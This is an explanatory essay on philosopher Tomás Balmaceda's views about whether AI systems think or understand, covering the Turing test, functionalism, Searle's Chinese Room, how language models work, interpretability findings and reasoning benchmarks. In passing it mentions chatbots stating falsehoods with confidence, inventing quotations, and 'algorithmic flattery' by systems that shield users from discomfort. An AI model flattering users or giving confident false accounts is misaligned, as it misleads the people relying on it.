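# Tomás Balmaceda on whether AI systems think, understand or have minds

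## Who Balmaceda is and the debate he draws on

Tomás Balmaceda is an Argentine philosopher, university teacher and writer who explains artificial intelligence to Spanish-speaking audiences. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA). In 2018 he taught introductory philosophy in UBA's distance-learning programme and philosophy of mind at UCES, a private university, according to *Sobre los autores*, contributor notes from the Argentine Society for Philosophical Analysis (SADAF). SABF's *Tomás Balmaceda*, an undated speaker's page, lists him at UBA and the Universidad de San Andrés, along with two books on contemporary society, *Cultura de la Influencia* and *Generación Invisible*. His most recent book is *Los últimos humanos*, written with Miriam de Paoli and Juan Marenco. He discussed it in a July 2026 interview, Política Argentina's *Tomás Balmaceda*.

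He also co-founded GIFT, the Grupo de Inteligencia Artificial, Filosofía y Tecnología, which is based at IIF, a philosophy institute in Buenos Aires that belongs jointly to SADAF and CONICET, Argentina's national research council. IIF (CONICET-SADAF)'s list of research groups gives four members: Balmaceda, Karina Pedace, Diana Pérez and Diego Lawler. They work in the analytic tradition on ethical, political, epistemological and metaphysical problems of AI. Balmaceda and Pedace coordinate the group, according to IIF (CONICET-SADAF)'s *Karina Pedace*. Balmaceda's interest in AI predates ChatGPT. Aprender de Grandes' *#110 Tomás Balmaceda, el sindicalista de la filosofía* (2021), a podcast episode released a year before ChatGPT, presents him as a philosopher of mind, technology and AI.

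Before Balmaceda turned to chatbots, he spent years on the question of what entitles people to see a mind in someone else. His academic writing from the 2010s is about the mind, particularly how people attribute minds to one another. Philosophers call this everyday ability common-sense psychology, and it is the subject of his 2014 book *Psicología de sentido común*. These notes do not include the subject of his doctoral thesis, and Brunsteins (2017), in *Tomás Balmaceda, Psicología de Sentido Común*, a review in SADAF's journal, does not mention a link between the thesis and the book. As Brunsteins describes it, the first half of the book covers theories on which other people's beliefs and wishes are hidden inner states that an observer has to infer. Balmaceda groups these together as "the Cartesian approach". The second half covers newer theories on which people often grasp what someone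 feels or intends directly from face, gesture and posture while interacting with them. He concluded that no single mechanism explains how people understand each other, and he wanted models that give the body a larger role and cover emotions as well as beliefs.

### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper in the journal *Mind*, with the question "Can machines think?", which he then replaced with a game. Answering the original question would first require defining "machine" and "think". Turing argued that if ordinary usage defined these words, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

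In the original game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with them and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Most later writers simplify this to a judge who has to tell a machine from a human, which is what people now usually mean by the Turing test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions.

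In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, since the only way to check would be to be that other person. In practice, people assume as a courtesy that others think, and he thought a machine that could discuss its sonnet as well as a human author should get the same courtesy. This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who points out that we have evidence about other people besides their conversation, since they have bodies and brains like ours and grew up as we did.

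Balmaceda's early work, including the 2018 chapter *Corporalidad y atribución psicológica*, bears on that weakness. The chapter describes the "second-person perspective", one of the newer theories of how people understand each other. According to this theory, people pick up each other's emotions from posture, tone of voice and above all the face, without having to infer them. Turing deliberately removed all these cues by using typed messages, because he wanted to separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. But if the theory is right, his game also removes much of what people normally rely on to recognise a mind.

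It is also generally difficult to detect a mental ability with a test of behaviour, a problem Balmaceda had already encountered in research on children. Balmaceda (2016) reviews the false-belief test, in which a child watches Sally put a ball away, sees another girl move it while Sally isn't looking, and has to say where Sally will search. For years psychologists took a correct answer as the sign that a child understands that others can have mistaken beliefs. Then the psychologists Candi Peterson and Michael Siegal gave the test to deaf children. Those who had learned sign language from deaf parents passed at about four, like hearing children. Among deaf children of hearing parents, who mostly learned to sign only at school, 83% failed. The test evidently measured language as well as the understanding of minds. Balmaceda also reports Paul Bloom and Tim German's point that understanding other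 people involves much more than passing this test.

Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose his imitation game, because it thinks in a way unlike ours. This did not bother him, since he was interested in a machine that could win. Whether a machine could win without thinking is a harder question, and the answer depends on what thinking is.

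### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of what causes it, what it causes and how it connects with other mental states, whatever it is made of. In a person, damage to the body causes pain, which leads to wincing, a wish for the pain to stop and more care next time. An octopus has a very different nervous system, with most of its neurons in its arms, but if it has a state with the same causes and effects, a functionalist will say that it is in pain too. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used the octopus in the 1960s to argue against the idea that pain simply is a particular state of the brain.

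The definition doesn't mention neurons, so it doesn't rule out silicon. A computer would have a mind if it had states that stood in the right relations to its inputs, its outputs and each other. Functionalism doesn't imply that any actual computer meets that condition, or that a machine which wins the imitation game does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly well only by looking up replies in an enormous table, which holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. A functionalist can deny that this machine thinks, because under functionalism having a mind depends on the process that produces the answers, which the imitation game doesn't test.

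The version of functionalism that matters most for AI treats thinking as computation, the handling of inner representations according to rules. Balmaceda describes this view in the 2018 chapter, where he calls it classical cognitivism. He explains that computations are formal, so in principle different physical systems can carry out the same one. His example is the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained vision on three levels: the task the system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical material that runs the algorithm. The levels constrain each other only loosely. The body belongs to the bottom level, where anything else that could run the algorithm might replace it. Balmaceda also cites the philosopher Susan Hurley's image of the classical mind as a sandwich, with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling.

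Balmaceda calls this the "forgetting" of the body, and much of the chapter is about philosophers who want to restore the body to accounts of the mind but disagree about its role. He takes from the British philosopher Andy Clark a distinction between two claims, both called embodied cognition. The first is that the body is a working part of a larger mechanism that also includes the brain and some of the surroundings. This is still functionalism, applied to more than the brain, so a machine with the right equipment could have a mind. The second is that the details of the human body contribute something to the human mind that nothing else could supply. Anyone who argues that a computer cannot think because it has no body needs to say which claim they mean, since only the second is a lasting obstacle, and only to a mind like ours.

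### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known attack on the computational view in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he had probably not eaten it, although the story didn't mention this. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

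Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to match incoming symbols with symbols to hand out, identifying them purely by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside regard the incoming symbols as questions about a story and the outgoing ones as answers. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

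In later work Searle put the argument into steps:

1. Programs are syntactic: they deal with symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third step. His conclusion is narrower than people often think. He denied only that a machine would think just because it ran a certain program. He regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think.

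Searle's argument has a weak spot where it moves from programs to running programs. A program on paper is only syntax, but a computer running it is a physical object in which some events cause others. David Chalmers made this point in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. That reasoning is faulty, and a defender of Searle has to explain why the original argument doesn't have the same fault.

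In his paper, Searle already answered several objections that he had met while presenting the argument. According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a whole system, which includes the rulebook, the paper and the stored symbols, and that system does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

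This is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing his activity brings about can understand either, which is the point in dispute. A functionalist can say that by following billions of rules the man is running a second mind, whose thoughts are as hidden from him as the workings of his own visual system. Searle found this absurd, and many readers agree with him. But the thought experiment only shows how things seem to the man, and the functionalist doesn't claim that he is the one who understands.

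Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer which only takes in and puts out symbols would not understand them. They propose putting it inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see a hamburger, pick it up and connect the word with the thing. Searle first replied that this concedes his point, because it adds causal contact with the world to the running of a program. He then imagined himself in the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and has only more symbols to work with.

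Here too, the man may be the wrong place to look for understanding. If words get their meaning from how a system connects them with things, then what matters is how the robot interacts with hamburgers. Searle's robot also still has the structure of Hurley's sandwich, with the program as the filling between a camera and some motors. Philosophers who think the body shapes thought from the start would object to that structure before asking whether the man inside understands anything.

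### How a language model produces text

Schank's programs worked from knowledge that people had written down for them, so they were easy to compare to a rulebook. Nobody writes the rules of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its developers start with a neural network, which is a long chain of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. They train it on a huge collection of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The procedure shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the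 penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

After this stage the model can continue a text, but it won't reliably answer a question, because in ordinary documents one question often follows another. So developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also train more recent models extensively on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result.

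The model takes the user's message and calculates probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The capital of Argentina is", the most likely token may be "Buenos", and after that "Aires" is close to certain. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022 wrote all its replies this way.

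## 2022 to 2024: his arguments about ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people took its fluent conversation, the kind of evidence Turing's game relies on, as a sign that it might think. It is unclear what Balmaceda made of this over the next two years. His earliest known dated statement about whether language models understand comes from a 2025 lecture, though his columns and interviews from 2022 to 2024 may contain an earlier one. His position on Searle and functionalism in these years is so far undocumented, including whether he accepted the conclusion of the Chinese Room or thought that a machine could have a mind in principle.

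Balmaceda signed a joint statement on how Argentina should respond to AI. On 6 August 2024 Ignacio Mastroleo, who works on bioethics, read a first version to the science and technology committee of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. The revised text, in *Inteligencia artificial y regulación en Argentina*, is by Mastroleo and the four members of GIFT, including Pedace and Balmaceda. They ask the country to "parar la pelota" ("stop the ball", a football expression) and think seriously with experts from every relevant field before it passes a general AI law. They make an exception for uses that people already face, such as AI in healthcare, which need answers sooner than a general law could provide.

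They argue for including philosophers on the grounds that an AI algorithm is a possible answer to a practical question, and that a good answer may belong to the wrong question. In their example, driver-assistance software might get one car from A to B faster when the better question is how to improve transport for the whole of Buenos Aires. They conclude that a debate about regulation needs people who will ask whether the question is the right one. This would hold whether or not machines think, since an employer can also hire a very clever person to solve the wrong problem. The text doesn't discuss machine minds, call any claim about them exaggerated or blame anyone for the excitement, so Balmaceda's own view of the hype in these years is also unknown.

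His earlier work suggests an argument about fluent conversation, although he isn't on record as applying it to ChatGPT. The first version of ChatGPT offered only typed text, like Turing's game. If the second-person theory he described in 2018 is right, ChatGPT's replies were weaker evidence of a mind than the same words from someone speaking in person.

That conclusion is modest. Someone reading a letter can't see a face either, but still has good reason to think that somebody wrote it. Until recently, though, almost every fluent letter had a human author, so fluency was a reliable sign of a mind. It is less reliable now that programs can produce fluent text by predicting tokens. This doesn't show that the programs have no mind, because the theory is about how people recognise minds, and something could have a mind that nobody recognises.

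The 2018 chapter doesn't settle the question of principle either, because that depends on whether other equipment could do the body's work.

### A language model worked out by hand

Language models have revived discussion of Searle. Valor Yébenes (2025) observes in *La inteligencia artificial como cuestión empírica* that the current debate has taken up and extended Searle's criticisms of Turing. Candiotto (2025) describes in *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* the inference that made the Chinese Room relevant again, which is that anything good with language must be able to reason, and anything that can reason must understand.

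To see how the argument applies to a language model, suppose a woman who knows no Spanish has a printout of all the model's adjustable numbers, with instructions in English for the arithmetic. Someone hands her five code numbers for the words "El gato duerme en la" ("The cat is sleeping on the"). She looks up each code in a table to get a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds according to the instructions until she has a score for every token in the vocabulary. For brevity, this example has only three candidates, with invented scores.

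| Next word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cama (bed) | 3 | 20.1 | 72% |
| silla (chair) | 2 | 7.4 | 27% |
| sopa (soup) | −1 | 0.4 | 1% |

She gets the third column by raising the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score. She then divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. To choose a word, she draws a number from 1 to 100. Numbers up to 72 mean "cama", 73 to 99 mean "silla", and 100 means "sopa". She draws 41, writes down the code for "cama", adds it to the other five and starts again on the longer text.

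With a real model this would take far too long. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token it processes. At one per second, each token would take her about 11,000 years, and the first five words would take about 55,000 if each word is one token. But Searle's argument only requires that a person could carry out each step without understanding Spanish, not that anyone finishes.

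By Searle's reasoning, the woman has produced a sensible Spanish sentence without knowing what "cama" means. She knows even less than Searle does in his own example. In *Mentes, cerebros y programas*, the Spanish text of his 1980 paper, he supposes that he might not be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless drawings, but she doesn't even know that her numbers stand for writing. Yet she has done everything the computer does, so running the model can't be enough for understanding. Candiotto explains this as the difference between using language and merely mentioning it. To use the word "cama", a speaker has to know how to refer to something in the world, and the woman can't learn from her calculation that beds exist.

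Defenders of the systems reply would ask whether the whole system understands Spanish, rather than the woman, who is doing the job of a computer's processor. The system is made up of the woman, the printout, the instructions and her pages of unfinished sums. The 55,000 years the work would take supports their argument, because nobody lives that long and thousands of people would have to share it, each passing the papers to the next. None of them would need to know Spanish, and the sentence would come out the same whoever did which part, so if anything understood Spanish, it would not be one of these workers.

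But the systems reply shows only that the clerks' ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. It gives no reason to think that it does. To give one, a functionalist would have to show that something in the calculation plays the role that a belief about a cat plays in a person. For example, the same state should help the system say where the cat is, work out that the bed isn't free, and change its answer on learning that the cat has woken up and left.

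Many people will still find it absurd that heaps of paper could understand Spanish. In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a reason to distrust this reaction. They imagined a man waving a magnet in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark because he is waving far too slowly. He would be wrong to conclude that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Similarly, a calculation that takes thousands of years per word may look nothing like understanding because it is so slow. However, physicists had plenty of independent evidence about light, while it is still disputed whether understanding is a kind of computation.

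Since 2023 ChatGPT has also accepted images, which makes the robot reply relevant. Suppose the woman also receives a photograph of a cat on a chair, converted into numbers. The score for "silla" rises to 4 and the score for "cama" falls to 1, so the probability of "silla" is about 95%. The choice of word now depends on where an actual cat was. Searle would answer that she has only received more numbers.

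Candiotto retells Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel's 2002 version of this answer, in which the robot announces in Chinese that it has just seen a picture of a big, fat Buddha. Neither the robot nor Searle, who is working inside its skull, has experienced seeing one. Bringsjord and Noel conclude that progress in robotics only produces better "animal zombies", which behave like animals but experience nothing.

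This version is about conscious experience, though, while the original was about understanding. A system might reliably connect the word "silla" with chairs without any experience of seeing them. That would show that it doesn't understand the word only if understanding requires consciousness. Searle believed that the two are closely connected, but a functionalist will ask for an argument for that connection.

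### Rules that nobody wrote

A person who knows Chinese could have written Searle's rulebook, whereas training produced the woman's numbers. This makes no difference to Searle's argument, because she follows the same steps and learns no Spanish either way. Most functionalists should agree. If a programmer had typed in the same 175 billion numbers by luck, the two models would work identically, and it would be odd to say that only one of them understands.

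The difference between a handwritten program and a trained model could matter to someone who thinks that a word's meaning depends on its history. In a handwritten program, "cama" is connected to beds only through the programmer, who knows what a bed is. In a trained model, the connection goes through the many people who wrote about beds because they had slept in them, and whose sentences were used to train the model. So the model's "cama" has some causal connection with real beds, even without a camera. But such a connection can't be sufficient for meaning, though it may be necessary, because a recording of a song is also causally connected with the singer and doesn't understand the song.

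The origin of the rules also affects what outsiders can know about them. Schank's team could point to the part of their program that described how restaurants work. Nobody can read the numbers of a language model that way. This makes it harder to show either that the model understands anything or that it contains only superficial patterns. The Chinese Room argument doesn't help determine which is true, because it applies to every rulebook in the same way.

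Philosophers at the University of Buenos Aires were discussing Searle's argument long before ChatGPT. In *La inteligencia artificial en cuestión*, Skidelsky (2001) did not challenge its premises but tried to trivialise it, to show that ascribing a mind to anything other than a human being is ultimately a matter of decision. On this view, Searle and his critics could agree on every fact about the woman and her papers and still disagree about what to call it. That is fairly plausible for "understand", which people already stretch to cover dogs and small children. It is much less plausible for pain, since whether an octopus is in pain doesn't seem to depend on what anyone decides.

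### Diana Pérez on how people treat machines

Balmaceda's GIFT colleague Diana Pérez (2024) argues in *La IA entre nosotros* that a machine gets its status as intelligent from the way people interact with it. She relies on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims. Dennett's example is a chess computer too complicated for even its designers to predict from its design, so an opponent does best to ask what the most rational move would be. People take the design stance towards a thermostat, by contrast, and ask what it was built to do. According to Pérez, designers build AI so that people adopt the intentional stance without thinking. When a conversation with ChatGPT flows, users feel that there is another consciousness at the other end, until it replies that it is an AI system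 designed by OpenAI. Pérez expressly sets aside whether machines "really" think.

Her account explains why people treat ChatGPT as a thinker, but it can't show whether they are right to. She notes that people also attribute mental states to toys and fictional characters. She also holds that nobody can take both stances at once, just as nobody can see both the duck and the rabbit at once in the ambiguous drawing. This seems too strong, because a programmer can expect a chess program to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, while knowing which part of the code makes it do so. Dennett presented the stances as different ways of predicting the same system, and using one doesn't require forgetting the other.

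Pérez also holds marketing responsible for some of the excitement. In her view, the label "artificial intelligence" survives because products that carry it sell better. She says these systems make mistakes and are as good or as bad as the people who design them, contrary to the public belief that they don't fail and are better than people. She thinks the intentional stance makes this harder to see. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, she recommends going back to the design stance, which makes it clear that people chose what the system is for, which past decisions it learned from and how many wrong refusals are acceptable. She is less interested in computers seizing power than in the intolerance, segregation and inequality that she believes existing systems are already increasing.

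## 2025 and 2026: correlation without understanding

In *Educar entre algoritmos*, a lecture to schoolteachers for the Santillana Compartir programme, Balmaceda (2025) described AI's so-called intelligence as "una acción basada en correlaciones, no en comprensión o razonamiento" ("an action based on correlations, not on understanding or reasoning").

His slides begin with William Harvey, the English doctor who showed that blood circulates, and then turn to the French philosopher René Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes discusses Harvey's discovery shortly before he turns to machines. He thought that the human body was a machine and that animals were nothing more than machines. He wrote that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but he gave two tests for telling a mechanical human from a real one.

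### Descartes's two tests

Balmaceda quotes Descartes's test of conversation. Descartes allows that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place or crying out that it hurts when touched in another. But he says it would never arrange its words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said in its presence, which even the dullest person can do.

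The slides leave out Descartes's other test, which is action. A machine might do some things better than any person, but its failures at others would show that it wasn't acting from knowledge. Descartes called reason a universal instrument because it serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought it "morally" impossible, meaning impossible for practical purposes, to fit enough parts into a machine for it to cope with everything in life.

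Language models undermine that reasoning. If a message is 20 tokens long and only ten tokens would make sense at each position, there are 10²⁰ possible messages, or about 570 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The model can't store a separate reply to each message. It runs the same calculation on all of them, so at least for text, it is something like the universal instrument that Descartes thought no machine could be.

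In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular human character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Descartes's test was harder than a five-minute chat, since he wanted fitting answers to everything. Chatbots still sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, but so do people. Since Descartes only required a machine to answer as well as the dullest people do, current chatbots seem to pass his test.

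It is harder to say whether AI passes the test of action. One model can now draft a contract, repair a program and explain a blood test without a special part for each job. But Descartes meant all the occasions of life, and many of these require a body, so a chatbot's good explanation of how to bathe a baby doesn't show that it could bathe one.

If chatbots pass the conversation test, Descartes was wrong to believe either that machines can't think or that only a thinking being could talk this well. The slides quote Descartes without a conclusion, and without a recording of the lecture it is unclear which mistake Balmaceda had in mind. Balmaceda's line about correlations fits the view that a machine can talk well without thinking. He may have used the passage only to show teachers how old the question is.

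### Minerals and human labour

On the slide about correlations, Balmaceda writes that AI is not so intelligent, and not so artificial either. He says it depends on mined minerals, energy, computing infrastructure and invisible human work. He cites the Australian researcher Kate Crawford, who argues in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and traces the industry back to places such as a lithium mine in Nevada.

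Some of the invisible work is unpleasant. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

This is a useful correction for anyone who thinks of AI as immaterial, but it has little to do with whether AI thinks. A brain also runs on energy and raw materials, and children learn from years of other people's work. The Kenyan workers also differ from the chess player hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a fake chess-playing machine of the 18th century, because they had finished their work before the ChatGPT user typed a question.

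### Does AI work by correlation?

In his sentence about intelligence, Balmaceda claims that AI works by correlation, doesn't reason, and doesn't understand. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

"Correlation" is a better description of how a language model learns than of what it ends up doing. Everything a model learns from predicting tokens comes from statistical patterns in text, but a system can learn from correlations without merely storing them. A child who has seen enough worked sums may learn to add, and can then do new ones. The later training on mathematics and programming fits Balmaceda's description less well, since it rewards right answers instead of likely next words.

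Researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable topic, and traced which features influenced which. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

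If the model had simply associated Dallas with Austin, its answer wouldn't have changed, because Dallas was still in the text. It must have reached Austin at least partly by way of Texas. But the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which fits Balmaceda's description. And they got a satisfying explanation from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So "correlations" is too simple a description of some of what models do, but nobody knows how much.

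### Does AI reason?

If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that support it, the Dallas example is a small piece of reasoning. Mathematics provides much larger examples. In July 2025, two months before Balmaceda's slides went online, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

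The evidence since then is much stronger. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a version that a program could check step by step, rejecting any step that merely sounded right. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

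Those agents had a human proof to follow, so the Axiom project might be seen as a very careful reproduction of human solutions. That would fit Balmaceda's claim that AI learns from human examples and reproduces both our solutions and our prejudices. But there was no human solution to reproduce for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof, which passed the proof checker Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

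An agent can submit a bad step to the checker, see it fail and try again, but a long proof offers so many possible steps that blind guessing would never finish one. The agent also has to pick out promising steps, and doing that well is a large part of what people admire in a mathematician. This counts against a sceptic who might say that the checker does the reasoning while the model only guesses.

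Puzzles test more directly whether a model can deal with something unfamiliar. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions, so the player must work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

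There was more evidence for Balmaceda's view when he gave his lecture. On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% in May 2025, as François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. The following month Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with 3 discs and 1,023 with 10. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as the number grew, even when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle.

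This looks like an imitation of reasoning that fails on harder cases. But Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that the models had to write out every move, and that long solutions hit the limit on answer length. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models could write one. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Most people would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, which wouldn't prove that they can't reason.

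So the claim that AI doesn't reason was doubtful in 2025 and is now false, unless reasoning requires understanding. A defender of Balmaceda could argue that reasoning does require it, since nobody can really reason about Texas without knowing what Texas is, but then saying that AI doesn't reason adds nothing to saying that it doesn't understand.

### Does AI understand?

A follower of Searle can accept all of these results. The woman who works through a language model by hand could carry out the Texas experiment too. Her instructions would tell her to replace some numbers with others, and she would end up with the code for "Sacramento" without learning that her papers had anything to do with cities. The researchers called those features "Texas" after looking at the texts that activated them.

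Computer-checked proofs fit Searle's argument especially well. The checker accepts or rejects each step by its form alone, and hardly anyone thinks it understands group theory. A follower of Searle would say that the agents had a much harder job than the checker but were also just handling symbols.

A functionalist will say that the Texas features play part of the role of a belief. Dallas activates them, they lead to the answer "Austin", and replacing them changes that answer in the right way. But a person's idea of Texas does much more. It might also help them find Texas on a map or remember a hot week in Houston. Functionalism doesn't specify how much of that role is enough, so even a functionalist can remain unsure after seeing the experiment.

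Searle's position has a drawback too. Someone who relies on it can't cite a program's failures, such as a chatbot's invented quotations, as evidence that it doesn't understand, because on this view even a chatbot that never made a mistake wouldn't understand anything.

Balmaceda contrasts correlation with understanding, which suggests that his reason for denying that AI understands is how it works. The Texas experiment therefore counts against his argument to some extent. Such experiments don't affect Searle's argument, but that argument doesn't depend on correlations, since it also covers handwritten programs.

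### What he told teachers

Balmaceda used his scepticism to lower expectations. He told the teachers that pupils and their families share the same prejudices and fantasies about generative AI, and that it is a tool to use with judgement, not a "panacea universal" for knowledge. But he also called AI the fastest and most pervasive disruption that education has faced, though not the first. He thought it paradoxical that teachers expect skill with AI to be central to their pupils' future but don't discuss it in the classroom.

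He lists automated assessment and real-time feedback among the opportunities, which is awkward for someone who thinks that AI understands nothing. Marking a spelling test takes no understanding, but useful comments on an essay seem to require a grasp of its argument. He could reply that a tool can produce useful comments without grasping anything. If so, whether AI understands matters less in the classroom than whether its comments are good, which a teacher can check by reading them. He lists accuracy and over-dependence among the challenges.

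### *Los últimos humanos* and recommendation algorithms

*Los últimos humanos* (Balmaceda, De Paoli and Marenco, 2026) is about what algorithms do to people. It objects to a life in which every second has to be productive or on display, and in which "sicofancia algorítmica" (algorithmic flattery) protects people from any discomfort. It defends the right to be bored and the dignity of being imperfect. The "last humans" are the last generation to remember life before digital technology and the first that has to decide whether to give in to the automation of everything. The publisher's description doesn't mention machine minds, and it is unclear whether the book discusses them. The complaint doesn't depend on machines having minds, since a system can flatter people without understanding them.

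In his July interview with Política Argentina, Balmaceda blames recommendation algorithms for degrading public conversation. He says TikTok's "For You" page replaced posts from people the user follows with posts an algorithm predicts the user will like, and other companies copied it. These systems measure success by interactions, and polemical or extreme posts often get more interactions than moderate ones.

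The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 shows how this can happen. It estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.185, while an inflammatory post with a 5% chance of each would score 0.70. The code also penalised posts that users were likely to report, with a weight of −369, but even a 0.1% chance of a report would leave the inflammatory post at about 0.33, still well ahead. "Correlation without understanding" describes this calculation much better than it describes a language model writing a proof.

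Balmaceda also complains that users can't see why they get a politician's post instead of one from their friends. He says the result is an archipelago in which people on the same network no longer talk about the same things. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied a related worry, political polarisation. They gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, and reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms but their level of polarisation didn't change significantly. This doesn't refute Balmaceda, because people could lose their common topics without becoming more polarised.

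In the Política Argentina interview he says that the feed contains what "un algoritmo entiende que es mejor para nosotros", which translates naturally as "what an algorithm judges to be best for us". *Entender* usually means "to understand", and a year earlier he had denied that AI understands, but *entender que* can also mean "to judge that", as when a newspaper reports that a court "entiende que" a law is invalid. He immediately adds that the measure is based on interactions. Taken literally, even "judges" would imply some kind of mind, but people say the same of chess programs without meaning much by it. The phrase is weak evidence of any view about machine minds, especially since he was talking about recommendation systems and not about chatbots.
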